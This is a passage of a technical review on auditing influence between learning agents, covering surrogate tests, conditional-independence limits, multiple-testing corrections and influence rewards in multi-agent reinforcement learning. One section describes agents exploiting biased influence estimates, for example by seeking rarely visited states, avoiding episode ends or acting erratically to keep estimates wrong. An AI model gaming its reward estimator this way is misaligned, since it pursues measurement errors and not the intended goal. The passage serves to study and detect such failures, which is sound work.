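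Part of the reason may be that learning agents keep adapting to each other after exploration has levelled off. In the public goods game, 95.7% of the late records passed a standard test for constant probabilities with one learner, but 43.7% passed with four. In the congestion game, 56.8% passed. Seeds with fewer passing records tended to have more false positives in that game, but the correlation was moderate, and the researchers did not identify what caused the remaining changes.

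Shuffling within blocks also fails if behaviour changes quickly inside a block. In random sequences whose frequencies varied by an average of about 20 percentage points within a block, the false-positive rate reached 31.75%. The number of blocks matters less when change is slow. In a smaller test with 200 pairs, the false-positive rate was 78.0% with four blocks, 16.5% with eight, and 5.5% or less at every setting tried from 16 to 256 blocks.

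Shuffling within blocks can also miss slow influence. Papadopoulos and Psannis added agents that ignored everything they saw and cooperated at random with a falling probability. These agents could still affect the learners through the number of cooperators. Their influence came largely from the gradual decline in their cooperation, which shuffling within blocks leaves in the surrogates. The within-block test found the influence in 43.17% of pairs, compared with 57.5% when the researchers excluded the early rounds and used a full shuffle. An auditor who expects one agent to shift another's habits over thousands of rounds should therefore not rely on the within-block test alone.

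### Finding links that exist

A test that never finds anything has no false positives, so Papadopoulos and Psannis also measured power. They took pairs from separate runs and, with a fixed probability, replaced the target's action with the source's previous action. The table gives the share of 200 public goods pairs in which each test found a link:

| Share of steps selected for copying | Full shuffle, all rounds | Last 4,000 rounds only | Conditioning on training time | Shuffle within blocks |
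|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.5% | 6.5% | 3.0% |
| 2% | 100% | 26.5% | 21.0% | 39.5% |
| 4% | 100% | 48.5% | 58.0% | 82.5% |
| 8% | 100% | 82.0% | 98.0% | 100% |

The full shuffle gives the same answer with or without a link, so its results can't show whether a link exists. Shuffling within blocks was the most sensitive of the other methods. When 4% of steps were copies, it found 82.5% of the links, while conditioning on training time found 58.0%. In the congestion game, the figures were 89.0% and 61.0%. This comparison is fair because both methods used the same pairs and rounds. The method that excludes the early rounds is at a disadvantage here because it keeps only a third of the data, in which the source hardly varies.

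When 2% of steps were copies, every method that controlled false positives missed more than half of the links, even with up to 12,000 rounds of data. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that two agents are independent. The injected links were simple copies with a one-step delay, and a learned response spread over several steps might be easier or harder to detect.

The basic failure does not depend on how the agents learn or on the estimator. Agents that used neural networks gave the same 100% rate with a full shuffle, and 1.5% with the early rounds excluded. With continuous actions and a nearest-neighbour estimator, 39 of 40 unrelated pairs appeared linked. Shuffling within blocks reduced this to 4 of 40, but 40 pairs are too few to tell whether the rate is close to 5%.

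### Comparing repeated runs

An auditor who can repeat the whole training process can avoid pooling over time by using the ensemble method of Wollstadt and colleagues, which looks for neighbours across repetitions. To make surrogates, the auditor shuffles the target records between runs. This changes which source is paired with which target but keeps each record whole, so every trend stays at its original time. The null hypothesis is that a source predicts the target in its own run no better than it predicts the target in another run.

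Wollstadt and colleagues simulated two systems 150 times, with one affecting the other only during the middle third of each run. They pooled the repetitions within windows of 250 steps and used 500 surrogates to test for influence. Of the three windows they analysed, only the one in the middle third showed a significant link. In other simulations with 50 repetitions, the method usually found when a link began, but it also reported one link in the wrong direction.

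Papadopoulos and Psannis applied the same idea to their unrelated agents. Using all rounds, they found false links in 1 of 30 tests in the public goods game and in 2 of 30 in the congestion game. The trend no longer causes false positives in nearly every pair, but 30 tests are too few to show that the rate is 5%. The 95% interval for the congestion game runs from 1.8% to 21.3%. Each test needed 30 or 50 training runs.

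This method can still mistake a shared event for influence. If an apple appears on the left in some runs and on the right in others, both agents will tend to go to the side where it appears. Shuffling the runs breaks this agreement, so the original estimate looks unusually high. The auditor would have to condition on the apple's position or put it in the same place in every run.

### No test works for all continuous data

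Transfer entropy is zero when the target's next step is independent of the source's past once the target's own past is known, a property called conditional independence. Shah and Peters (2018) prove in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that no useful test of this property can be valid for all continuous data. This limit applies if the auditor measures continuous quantities such as position or speed.

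Let X be the source's past, Y the target's next step and Z the target's own past. If a test has a false-positive rate of at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, then its power is also at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which they are dependent given Z. Such a test is no better at detecting a link than reporting one at random 5% of the time, however strong the link is and however many samples the auditor has.

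The proof stores the source's behaviour, X, in the decimal places of Z. Suppose the source influences a robot whose most recent position is Z, and we change each recorded position by less than a billionth of a metre so that its final digits encode X. We can now work out X from the exact altered position, so X adds no further information and the transfer entropy is zero. But the altered data are almost identical to the original data, so a test that detects the influence in the original data will also report one in the altered data, where it is a false positive.

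This means that no software can test every continuous record without assumptions about how the agents behave. A given test may still work on a given pair of robots, since real positions are unlikely to contain such codes. A milder, realistic version of the problem arises when both agents respond to differences in Z that are too small for the test to resolve, because their shared response will then look like influence.

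The theorem does not apply when Z has only a few possible values. An agent with five actions and one step of history has five possible pasts. If it uses all its actions equally, each past occurs about 200 times in 1,000 steps, and the auditor can shuffle the source's actions among steps with the same past. With five steps of history there are 3,125 possible pasts, and most occur once or never, so there is little to shuffle. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2021) proves an upper limit on the power of any valid test when such repeats are rare.

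For continuous Z, the auditor can assume that behaviour changes smoothly and shuffle among steps with similar values of Z. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in a later paper also called *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, prove that for independent samples this adds at most

4 Σ (m − 1) d(X) d(Y)

to the false-positive rate. The sum runs over the groups of similar steps, m is the number of steps in a group, and d(X) and d(Y) are the largest differences within the group between the probability distributions of X and of Y. Because these differences are multiplied together, a group adds nothing if either agent's probabilities are constant within it.

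When Z is training time, this is the within-block shuffle. Suppose two agents cooperate only when they act randomly, and then half the time, and that they reduce their exploration as in the experiments above. If the auditor swaps only neighbouring rounds, the bound adds about 0.01 percentage points. For blocks of 375 rounds, the bound exceeds 100% and so provides no guarantee, although the measured rates were close to 5%.

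Shah and Peters propose a test based on prediction for the case where X and Y are single numbers. The auditor predicts X from Z and Y from Z, then checks whether the two prediction errors are correlated. With a large number of samples n, the test is reliable if the product of the mean squared errors in the two estimated averages is much smaller than 1/n and some milder conditions hold. With 10,000 samples, mean squared errors of 0.003 each give a product of 0.000009, well below 1/n, which is 0.0001. But the test misses an influence that makes the target's speed more erratic without changing its average.

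An auditor who can query the source's policy does not need these smoothness assumptions. *Anytime Valid Tests of Conditional Independence Under Model-X* (2022) describes the conditional randomization test, in which the auditor makes surrogates by drawing new source actions from their known probabilities given Z. For agents, Z must include everything the source saw and remembered when it acted. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (2018) instead reorders the recorded actions, choosing orders that better fit those probabilities more often.

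These methods also assume independent samples, but the steps of a trajectory are not independent. The source's observation at one step often depends on its action at the previous step, so later observations contain evidence about earlier actions. Freshly drawn actions would not fit those later observations. The auditor can avoid this problem by taking a single step from each of many separate runs.

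## What happens when an agent is trained on an inaccurate influence estimate?

An auditor can test an estimate of influence before acting on it. With an influence reward, the estimate goes straight into training at every step:

reward = task reward + β × estimated influence

Researchers choose the weight β on the influence estimate, and the learning algorithm then makes high estimates more common, whether they come from real influence or from errors. The harm from an error depends less on its size than on whether the agent can increase the error by changing its behavior.

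### Errors that are the same everywhere

If every estimate is twice the true value, the effect is the same as doubling β. Researchers usually set β by trial and error, so they correct for this kind of error without noticing.

A constant bias is also harmless if every episode has the same length. Suppose each estimate is 0.04 nats too high, the bias calculated earlier for two agents with five actions and 1,000 steps of data. In an episode of 100 steps with β = 1, every policy gains 4 points, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

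A constant bias in the influence reward can change which behavior earns the agent the most reward if the agent can decide when the episode ends. Suppose it earns 3 points for opening a door, which ends the episode, and values each step's reward 1% less than the previous step's. A false reward of 0.04 at every future step is worth 0.04/0.01 = 4 points, so the agent does better if it never opens the door. A negative bias can make the agent end the episode early, even by failing.

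### Noise

Random errors that average to zero don't change which policy is best, but they slow learning. If the rewards for two actions differ by d and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, the agent has to try each action about 8σ²/d² times before the difference is twice its standard error. With d = 0.05 and σ = 0.1, that is 32 tries per action, and doubling σ raises the number to 128.

An error counts as noise only if it varies from visit to visit. A network that wrongly predicts 0.05 nats of influence in one corner of a map will do so every time the agent goes there, until the network is retrained. These errors may cancel out when averaged over the whole map, but an agent rewarded for estimated influence will still learn to return to that corner if it can.

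### Rewards for states the model knows badly

Suppose two agents each choose between A and B and ignore each other, and the influence in each state is estimated only from the actions recorded there. For a state with n recorded visits, the plug-in estimate is too high by about 1/(2n) nats on average. An agent trained on this estimate receives about 0.025 nats of false reward in a state seen 20 times and about 0.0005 in one seen 1,000 times.

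The rarely seen state gives the agent 50 times as much reward as the familiar one, so the agent learns to go there. It would do so even if it really had 0.02 nats of influence in the familiar state.

If the counts include every visit, this problem partly corrects itself. Five more visits reduce the false reward to 0.02 nats. Between its 20th and 1,000th visits, the agent collects only about 2 nats (½ ln 50) of false reward. The error works like a novelty bonus, which researchers often add to encourage exploration.

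The correction takes longer when there are more actions. With five actions per agent, the bias is about 8/n nats after n visits, so it takes 400 visits to fall to 0.02 nats. On a large map, the agent can always find another state it has rarely seen. If the estimator uses only recent data, old states become rare again once the agent stops visiting them. An agent might also learn to act erratically because this keeps the estimates inaccurate.

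### Choosing the action with the highest estimate

Suppose five actions each have a true influence of 0.02 nats, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate gains no extra influence, but its estimated influence is 0.032 nats on average, almost 60% too high. With 32 actions, the highest estimate averages 0.041 nats, about twice the true value.

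This selection favours actions with unreliable estimates. If the estimate for a common action is almost exact and the estimate for a rare action has an error of 0.01, the agent picks the rare action half the time. In those cases, the rare action's estimate averages 0.028 nats. A policy trained on the estimates develops the same bias more gradually, by taking highly rewarded actions more often.

Overestimates are easier to correct than underestimates. When the agent tries an overrated action, it collects data that can lower the estimate. It avoids underrated actions, so it may never collect the data needed to correct those estimates.

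An inaccurate influence estimate can be useful for exploration. In *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021) trained a simulated robot arm to move an object. When exploring, the arm considered 32 random actions and took the one with the highest estimated effect on the object. It learned about twice as fast as with random exploration. Always taking the highest-scoring action worked better than choosing actions with probabilities that depended on their scores.

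An overestimate does little harm here, because the arm tries one unhelpful action and the model gets new data. Exploratory actions were also only 30% of the total. Rewarding an agent for influence is riskier because it changes what the agent is trying to achieve, so the agent may keep acting on the same overestimate.

### Paying only for visible targets

When agents used learned models, Jaques and colleagues rewarded them only for influencing agents in view, because the researchers expected the models to predict those agents better. In the best settings for both games, they also trained the predictor only on visible agents.

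The rule removes the reward for influencing agents whose behavior the model predicts poorly, but it also turns a constant bias into one that depends on distance. Suppose the model overestimates influence by 0.02 nats for every visible target. With a β of about 2.5, the best setting in Harvest, an agent that could see all four others would gain a false 0.2 points per step, and five such steps would be worth as much as an apple. If it moved out of sight of the others, it would lose this reward.

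Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that the rule could encourage agents to stay close together. They consider this reasonable in a social reward, since people also seek company. But it could hurt agents in Harvest, where they need to spread out so that apples can grow back. This may partly explain why agents with learned models scored only about half as much there as agents that used actual policies and were not subject to the rule.

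Agents may also stay close because their influence really is greater at short range. Jaques and colleagues describe an earlier game in which computer-controlled characters maximized their influence on a player's next state. The characters mostly stayed near the player, even though they calculated influence analytically instead of learning a model.

A researcher could separate these explanations by also giving the agent the average false reward for targets that are out of view. The constant bias would then no longer reward staying close, so any remaining attraction would have to come from real influence or from errors that vary with distance.

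### Rewards computed from counts

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, reward agents for affecting what happens to a teammate, not which action the teammate chooses. Their first method, EITI (exploration via information-theoretic influence), pays

ln [ p(teammate's next state | both agents' states and actions) / p(teammate's next state | teammate's own state and action) ]

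Both probabilities come from visit counts. In one test, two agents in a 30-by-30 maze had to pass through a door that opened only while one of them stood on a switch. The two agents can occupy about 810,000 combinations of squares, so they rarely visit most of them.

Rare combinations cause no error if the teammate's moves have predictable results, because one visit is enough to learn the correct probability. But suppose a move has two equally likely results, whatever the other agent does. On the first visit to a new combination, the observed result has a frequency of 1 given both agents and about 0.5 given the teammate alone, which produces a false reward of about ln(1/0.5) = 0.69 nats.

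The second method, EDTI (exploration via decision-theoretic influence), is meant to ignore influence that doesn't lead to reward. One part of its reward multiplies the teammate's expected future reward by

1 − p(next state | teammate alone) / p(next state | both agents)

In the example, this factor is 0.5 on the first visit, but it would be zero with the true probabilities. If the teammate expects 100 points, the false reward is about 50. An estimation error therefore matters most in states where the teammate expects a high reward.

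Wang and colleagues also gave agents an explicit novelty bonus of 10/√N points in the maze, where N is the number of times an agent had visited a state. This makes it hard to tell how much a false reward for rare states would have helped or harmed exploration. *PIMAEX* (2025), a later reward that combines curiosity with influence between agents, has the same problem.

Both methods solved the maze task and learned faster than the alternatives. In a second maze with several rooms, only one room contained a reward. After 7,400 training updates, EITI still gave all three doors equal value, while EDTI favored the one that led to the reward. The agents really could influence each other at all three doors, so EITI's failure was not an estimation error.

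For larger problems, Wang and colleagues replaced the counts with neural networks. In the maze, this reduced memory use from 1.6 gigabytes to 0.6 megabytes. The networks made the EDTI reward somewhat noisier, and the agents took slightly longer to learn.

The experiment in *Wanting to be Understood* (Fernando, Banarse and Osindero, 2025) has much smaller counts. Two agents move around a circle, and each receives a signal when it crosses the other agent, a fixed object, or a "shadow" that stays a fixed distance from the other agent. The signal does not identify what was crossed. One part of the reward measures how well the crossings an agent makes predict those it later observes while standing still. The other measures how well the crossings it observes predict those it then makes.

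Each agent keeps only the 20 most recent chunks of four steps. Its reward is the mutual information over all 20 chunks minus the mutual information over the oldest 15, so it is rewarded when mutual information has recently increased. The subtraction also removes most of the bias. If each half of a chunk has two possible patterns and every chunk is counted, the bias is 0.025 nats for 20 chunks and 0.033 for 15. The difference has an average error of only −0.008 nats, but it varies by about 0.03 nats.

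Fernando and colleagues warn that low counts can strongly affect what the agents learn, so they add pseudo-counts, which are imaginary observations spread over all possible outcomes. Suppose an agent has seen two chunks, one with A followed by A and the other with B followed by B. The plug-in estimate is 0.69 nats. Adding one imaginary observation of each combination reduces it to 0.06 nats.

Pseudo-counts also change what the agent gains from real influence. If copying is perfect in all 20 chunks, they lower the estimate from 0.69 to 0.41 nats. With only 15 chunks, the estimate falls to 0.36. The agent therefore gains about 0.05 nats by copying steadily for 20 chunks rather than 15, whereas without pseudo-counts it would gain nearly zero.

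Across five runs, agents with this reward spent more time crossing each other than crossing the object or the shadow, while agents rewarded only for curiosity did not. All episodes lasted 100 steps, so a constant bias could not have caused this preference. But the bias may have varied, because the number of usable chunks depends on how the agents move.

### Rewards computed from learned models

Seitzer and colleagues estimate how much an agent's choice of action affects an object's next position in a given situation. A network predicts a normal distribution over positions for each of several random actions. The influence is the average KL divergence between these predictions and their mixture. The approximation they use to calculate it can give negative values, which they replace with zero. This can bias the estimate slightly upward where there is no influence.

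They also tested the method on a task in which the arm picks up an object and moves it. They calculated whether the arm could reach the object in one step and compared these labels with the network's estimates. The estimate for a random situation with influence was higher than for a random situation without it 97% of the time. Performance declined gradually as they added noise to the observations.

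A harder test used random actions, so the arm could affect the object in only 3.3% of steps. The method was less accurate on this test but still performed fairly well. In one example, it missed several steps in which the arm hovered near the object without touching it.

These tests check the order of the estimates but not their size, so adding 0.1 nats to every estimate would leave the 97% unchanged. The right order is often enough to guide exploration, but the size matters when the agent has to weigh influence against a task reward.

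When the estimate was added to the reward as a bonus with a suitable weight, the arm reached a 60% success rate four times as fast as without it. With the bonus but no task reward, it learned to grasp, lift and hold the object within 2,000 episodes.

These experiments concern objects. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the same idea to pairs of agents and also uses neural networks with simplifying assumptions. An agent may be harder to predict than an object because its next state depends on a policy that can change during training.

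In *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022) reward transfer empowerment instead of ordinary influence. Transfer empowerment is the highest mutual information that the source could achieve with the target's next action by choosing its own action probabilities freely. For the target that copies the source nine times in ten, it is 0.53 bits even if the source picks A 99% of the time, while the ordinary influence would be 0.025 bits. The source can therefore settle on one good action without losing the reward.

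The disadvantage of transfer empowerment is that the model's errors about rare actions matter more. Suppose the target ignores the source and picks A half the time. The model correctly predicts A with a probability of 0.5 when the source takes its common action, but predicts 0.3 for the rare action because it has seen only ten examples. If the source takes the rare action 1% of the time, and each action is weighted by its frequency, the false influence is 0.0008 nats. Transfer empowerment gives 0.021 nats because it can weight the rare action as heavily as the common one.

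Van der Heiden and colleagues avoid part of this problem by querying the target's actual policy. They still use a learned model to predict what the target will observe, and a variational bound to estimate the mutual information. The bound can't exceed the true value if the averages are exact and the learned model is correct, but an error in the model can make the estimate too high.

The reward was tested in three tasks in which a speaker guides a listener to a landmark, with three training runs per method. In the simplest task, the listener's average distance from the landmark rose from 0.22 without the reward to 0.41 with it. In the hardest task, adding the reward reduced the distance from 0.52 to 0.44 and the collision rate from 0.60 to 0.27. The influence reward of Jaques and colleagues gave the largest distances in all three tasks, but the training methods also differed, so that comparison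 does not isolate the effect of the estimator.

### A reward computed from the agent's own policy

*Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction* (Jiang, Croft and Burke, 2024) rewards a robot for responding to a person. Because the influence runs from the person to the robot, the robot can estimate it using its own policy and needs no model of the person.

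The robot stores an expected reward for each action in each situation, which includes the other player's recent positions. A softmax converts these values into action probabilities. To find out what the robot would do without information about the other player, Jiang and colleagues average the stored values over all the other player's possible histories, then apply the softmax. The influence estimate is the entropy of the resulting probabilities minus the entropy of the robot's actual probabilities.

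This method differs from transfer entropy in two ways. It gives every history equal weight, however often it occurs, and it averages the stored values instead of the probabilities. Suppose two histories are equally likely. The stored values for left and right are 10 and 0 after the first, and 0 and 1 after the second. The true influence is 0.37 nats, but this method gives an average of −0.23.

Histories that have never occurred can also create false influence. Suppose a robot values left at 10 and right at 0 after each of the ten histories it has seen, so it always goes left. If 90 other histories are possible and their stored values are still zero, averaging over all 100 gives 1 for left and 0 for right. The robot then seems much less certain without information about the other player, and the estimated influence is 0.58 nats when the true value is zero.

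Jiang and colleagues rescale the estimates so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 10. This removes any constant bias but magnifies errors when influence is weak. If there is no influence anywhere, the largest error still gets a score of 10.

The reward was tested in a game where two players approach each other along a corridor, each trying either to meet the other or to pass. When their goals matched, two agents with the reward succeeded in 92% of rounds, compared with 64% for two agents without it. When their goals conflicted, an agent with the reward won only 37% of rounds against one without it.

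In a study with 26 people, participants also cooperated better with the rewarded agent than with an ordinary one. In a smaller study with a physical robot and 10 people, they cooperated better with a robot rewarded for responding than with one penalized for it. The reward changed behaviour usefully, but these results do not show that it measured transfer entropy accurately.

### What the experiments establish about estimation error

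| Reward | Source of the estimate | Evidence about its error |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on visible agents | Learned model of other agents | Assumed to be smaller when the target is in view |
| EITI and EDTI | Visit counts or networks | Counts assumed accurate in small problems; networks compared with counts by learning speed |
| Influence on objects | Learned normal distributions | Measured by how well estimates separate influence from its absence |
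| Transfer empowerment | Variational bound and learned model | Not measured |
| Transfer entropy for a robot | The robot's stored values | Not measured |
| Mutual information over 20 chunks | Counts with pseudo-counts | Sensitivity to low counts acknowledged but not measured |

Good task scores don't show that an influence estimate is accurate, because an inaccurate estimate may still improve performance by encouraging exploration or bringing agents closer together. Training on an accurate estimate may also reduce performance if influence does not help with the task.

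### Remedies

The simplest remedy for estimates based on counts is to subtract the expected bias, which is 0.025 nats for a state with two actions per agent and 20 visits. This corrects the average, but individual estimates still vary by about 0.035 nats. Replacing negative results with zero then brings back about half the bias. Earlier sections described evidence that such corrections work on fixed records with enough data. The experiments above do not test whether such corrections improve training, although the subtraction that Fernando and colleagues use has a similar effect.

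Another approach is to calculate the predictive gain on each new response before adding it to the training data. The average error for the same state is then about −0.025 nats. This removes the agent's incentive to visit unfamiliar states but gives it a reason to avoid them.

An uncertainty penalty has the same drawback. Training several networks and subtracting a multiple of their disagreement from the reward would discourage the agent from seeking out unreliable estimates, but also from collecting the data that would improve them. Seitzer and colleagues found that the opposite, a bonus for disagreement between networks, was a viable way to explore. A penalty might therefore work better late in training than at the start, but this is untested here.

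Slower changes to the reward make learning more stable. Wang and colleagues update parts of the EDTI calculation only periodically because training was otherwise unstable. Jaques and colleagues raise β gradually, which also gives a predictor time to improve before its estimates have much effect. But if the estimator is already wrong, updating it slowly gives the agent longer to exploit the error. For example, if the estimate for the state with 20 visits is frozen while the agent visits that state 500 more times, the agent collects 12.5 nats of false reward. Updating the estimate after every visit reduces this to about 1.6 nats.

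Agents that learn from stored experience also need their old rewards recalculated, because those rewards contain errors from earlier versions of the model. Seitzer and colleagues retrained their model every 100 episodes and recalculated the stored influence estimates. They found that performance fell only slightly when they recalculated all the estimates much less often and otherwise updated only the newest.

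They also limited how much a wrong estimate could matter. The arm's task reward was −1 at each step until it reached the goal and 0 at the goal. They capped the influence bonus and also capped the total reward at 0, so no estimate of influence could give another state a higher reward than the goal. This safeguard is useful when the researcher knows the highest task reward. Giving a fixed bonus whenever the estimate passed a threshold, which would also ignore small errors, worked less well than the ordinary bonus.

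The most direct remedy in a simulation is to check the estimates against the target's actual policy at regular intervals. The researcher pauses training, samples recent steps, and calculates the influence twice, once with the estimator and once with the actual policy. The second calculation must average the policy over anything the source can't see, or the two will measure different quantities.

The sample used to check the estimator should come from the agent's current behaviour, because a model may be accurate on old data and wrong in the states the agent has learned to seek out. It also helps to group the errors by the number of visits, the distance between agents and how often the source takes the action. If the error is larger where the agent now spends more time, the agent is probably learning from the reward to exploit the estimator.

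Seitzer and colleagues ran a similar test on one training run without a task reward. Over 5,000 episodes, the steps with high estimates largely matched those in which the arm could affect the object. This is encouraging, but the object had no policy of its own. A similar test of an influence reward between learning agents would have to be repeated as the target's policy changed.

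## What can an audit of influence among agents establish?

An auditor who claims that one agent influences another needs an estimate that chance would rarely produce. Claiming that there is no influence requires evidence that the audit would have detected it if it existed. An audit can therefore provide good evidence of influence between a few pairs of agents but very little evidence that there is none between the other pairs.

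### Many pairs and few links

Suppose an auditor tests every pair in a team of 20 agents. Each agent could influence 19 others, so there are 380 ordered pairs. Suppose 10 of these pairs have a real link, and the test has a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 82.5%, which was the power of the within-block surrogate test described earlier when 4% of steps were copies.

On average, the test reports 0.825 × 10 = 8.25 real links and 0.05 × 370 = 18.5 false ones. More than two-thirds of the reported links are false, even though the test works as it should. The share of false links depends on how common real links are. With 100 real links, the same test would report about 83 real links and 14 false ones. With no real links, it would report 19, all of them false.

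The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 380 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/380, or about 0.00013, and the probability of any false link in the audit is at most 5%. A surrogate test needs at least 7,599 surrogates per pair to reach a p-value that low.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It allows some false links but limits their average share of the reported links, for example to 10%. The auditor ranks the 380 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank i at which the p-value is at most 0.10 × i/380, and reports every pair up to that rank. The limit holds if the tests are independent or positively related.

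Both corrections miss more real links. The table gives approximate averages for the example, assuming that the estimates scatter normally:

| Rule | Real links reported (of 10) | False links reported |
|---|---|---|
| 5% threshold for each pair | 8 | 18.5 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 20% limit | 4 | 1 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 10% limit | 3 | 0.3 |
| Bonferroni | 1.4 | 0.05 |

To get back to 82.5% power under the Bonferroni correction, the auditor would need a record roughly three times as long.

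Testing fewer pairs also helps. If only 40 pairs have any way to affect each other and the 10 real links are among them, an auditor using the Bonferroni correction finds about three links instead of one or two. The auditor has to choose the 40 pairs before looking at the estimates. Agents that never exchange messages may still influence each other through a shared file or environment, so a list of who messages whom may leave out real links.

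An auditor who can re-run the agents can instead use the 5% threshold only as a screen. About 27 pairs pass, few enough to check by changing the source's actions and watching the target. These checks won't recover the one or two real links that the first test missed.

These corrections don't help if the test itself is invalid. Dividing the threshold by 380, even with enough surrogates to test at that level, would still leave most of the false links that a full shuffle produces between agents whose exploration is falling.

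### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

In the example, the uncorrected test leaves about 353 pairs unreported, and only about two of them have a real link, mostly because links are rare. 97.4% of all pairs have no link, compared with 99.5% of the unreported pairs. An auditor who doesn't know how common links are can't calculate either percentage.

To support a claim that one agent does not influence another, an audit needs an upper bound on the influence. A lower bound is not enough, because influence of at least 0.01 nats could be any larger amount, and a lower bound of zero does not rule out any amount.

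For agents with few possible actions, the auditor can calculate an upper limit on the influence from a record. For example, with two agents that have five actions each, 1,000 steps and one step of history, the plug-in estimate averages 0.04 nats when there is no influence. If the auditor's estimate is also 0.04 nats, the true influence is below about 0.013 nats with 95% confidence, because an influence of 0.013 nats would give a higher estimate in about 95% of records. This assumes that the agents' probabilities stay constant, that one step of history is enough, and that any influence is spread over many situations. Without the last assumption, an average of 0.013 nats could come from an influence of 1.3 nats in 1% of steps.

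Where no such calculation is available, the auditor can inject links of known strength, as Papadopoulos and Psannis did, and run the same test. The smallest detectable influence is the weakest injected link that the test detects with a chosen power, such as 95%. In their public goods game, the within-block test detected every injected link when 8% of steps were copies. An auditor who finds nothing in a similar record has good evidence against copying in 8% of steps, and weaker evidence against copying in 4%.

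The auditor has to test injected links at the same threshold used in the real audit. A link that the test detects 82.5% of the time at the 5% threshold has only about a 14% chance of passing the Bonferroni threshold for 380 pairs.

Injected links also don't show whether the audit can detect other kinds of influence. A target may respond after ten steps, or only to one particular message. If the source sends that message once in 10,000 steps, a record of 1,000 steps has a 90% chance of not containing it.

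### Interventions and the rule of three

An auditor who can re-run the target can change the source's action and see whether the response changes. If the chance of a change is p, the probability of seeing none in n independent re-runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this "rule of three", if 300 re-runs produce no change, the chance of a change is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

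The limit applies only to the situations and alternative actions that the auditor tried. If the 300 re-runs start from ten saved points, with 30 at each, they sample only ten situations. Even if the target responded to the source in 26% of situations, the auditor would have about a 5% chance of picking ten points where it doesn't.

An audit of only a few cases can easily miss a small effect. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, gave language-model agents 450 tasks and varied only whether a piece of information came from a trusted or an untrusted source. The agents' actions differed in 5.4% of the cases the researchers class as competing and 1.7% of those they class as supporting. If each case had a 1.7% chance of showing a change, an auditor who tried 50 independent cases would see no change 42% of the time.

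Interventions on a whole team require many re-runs. At 300 for each of 380 pairs, the auditor needs 114,000. To have 95% confidence that all 380 limits of 1% hold at once, the auditor needs about 890 re-runs per pair, or about 338,000 in total.

The rule of three also assumes that the response never changes by itself, which is often false for language models. Suppose the target's answer differs from the original in 10% of re-runs, whether or not the auditor changes the source's message. With 300 re-runs of each kind, the message could still raise the rate of changes by up to about 4 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a target that always gives the same answer to the same input.

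Finally, the source may affect the target through something that the auditor neither changes nor records. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes a system that works out which agents' commands contributed to a particular accident or failure. The system reports a command as a cause only if re-running the events without it lowers the risk of the outcome by a set margin. Where the components are not deterministic, it repeats the re-runs and gives a confidence interval. Clearing an agent also requires assuming that all influence passes through the recorded messages, and the paper states this assumption openly. If messages are missing, the system considers every way in which they could have been present or absent, and reports a range of responsibility instead of one number.

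### Measuring the response to a planted change

*ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) measures how far language models adjust their stated values to those of other agents. The target model reads five other agents' answers to yes-or-no questions about a value, such as equality or wealth, then gives its own. The researchers instruct some of the five to strongly endorse or reject the value. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 10. The measure of influence is the slope of a line fitted to the target's scores against the other agents' average score. A slope of 0.5 means that the target's score rises by half a point, on average, for each one-point rise in the others' average.

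Averaged over 56 values, the slope ranged from 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.61 for Gemma3-27B. Because the researchers chose which way to push the other agents, these slopes are much stronger evidence of a causal effect than agreement in ordinary conversations. But the planted answers differ from ordinary ones in tone. In a test on ten values, the target's scores moved over a range of 6.12 points when the others expressed strong values, and 1.94 points when they only sounded confident. About a third of the effect may therefore come from confident phrasing.

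A slope near zero would not show that the target ignores the others, because a target that moves towards mild opinions and away from extreme ones could respond strongly and still have a slope of zero. For the same reason, it is unsafe to treat the slope as an upper bound on susceptibility, as Liu and colleagues suggest for values where a straight line fits poorly.

Averages can also hide strong influence on individual agents. The researchers planted a change in one agent of a network and measured how far the final agents moved, as a fraction of the planted change. Across 60 configurations, the final agents moved by 0.10 on average. The most affected agent moved by 0.20 on average, and by more than 0.3 in 15 configurations. This measure ignores the direction of movement, so random variation in the answers also raises it. Comparing two runs with no planted change would show how large that effect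 is.

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, assigned each of three language models a different label, a meaningless five-letter string, and filled the memories of eight agents per model with it. The 24 agents then talked in random pairs until they agreed on one label. In all seven model families tested, with 108 trials each, the agents most often agreed on the most capable model's label.

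When the three models came from different families but were nearly the same size, their labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials. The researchers conclude only that they can't call any of the three dominant. They were right not to claim equal influence, because in 108 independent trials, a label with a true chance of one third could win anywhere from about 24% to 42% of the time. Moderate differences could therefore easily go unnoticed.

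### Audits without interventions

If the auditor can see every agent's rewards, one option is to measure influence on those. Pieroth, Fitch and Belzner (2024), in *Detecting Influence Structures in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define the impact of agent i on agent j as

average over situations of [ highest Q − lowest Q ]

where Q is j's expected long-run reward relative to its average, and i's action varies while everyone else's stays fixed. The algorithm learns Q from observed states, actions and rewards, then looks up the actions that i did not take.

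This differs from mutual information. An agent that takes another's coins has an impact on it even if the other never changes its behaviour. The measure also ignores how often i takes each action, so it describes what i could do to j, not what i usually does.

Pieroth and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated impact is at most twice the largest error in Q. If every learned value is within 0.1 of the true one, an estimated impact of 0.05 means the true impact is at most 0.25. An auditor needs an upper limit like this to claim that influence is absent, but can seldom know the largest error in Q without knowing the true values.

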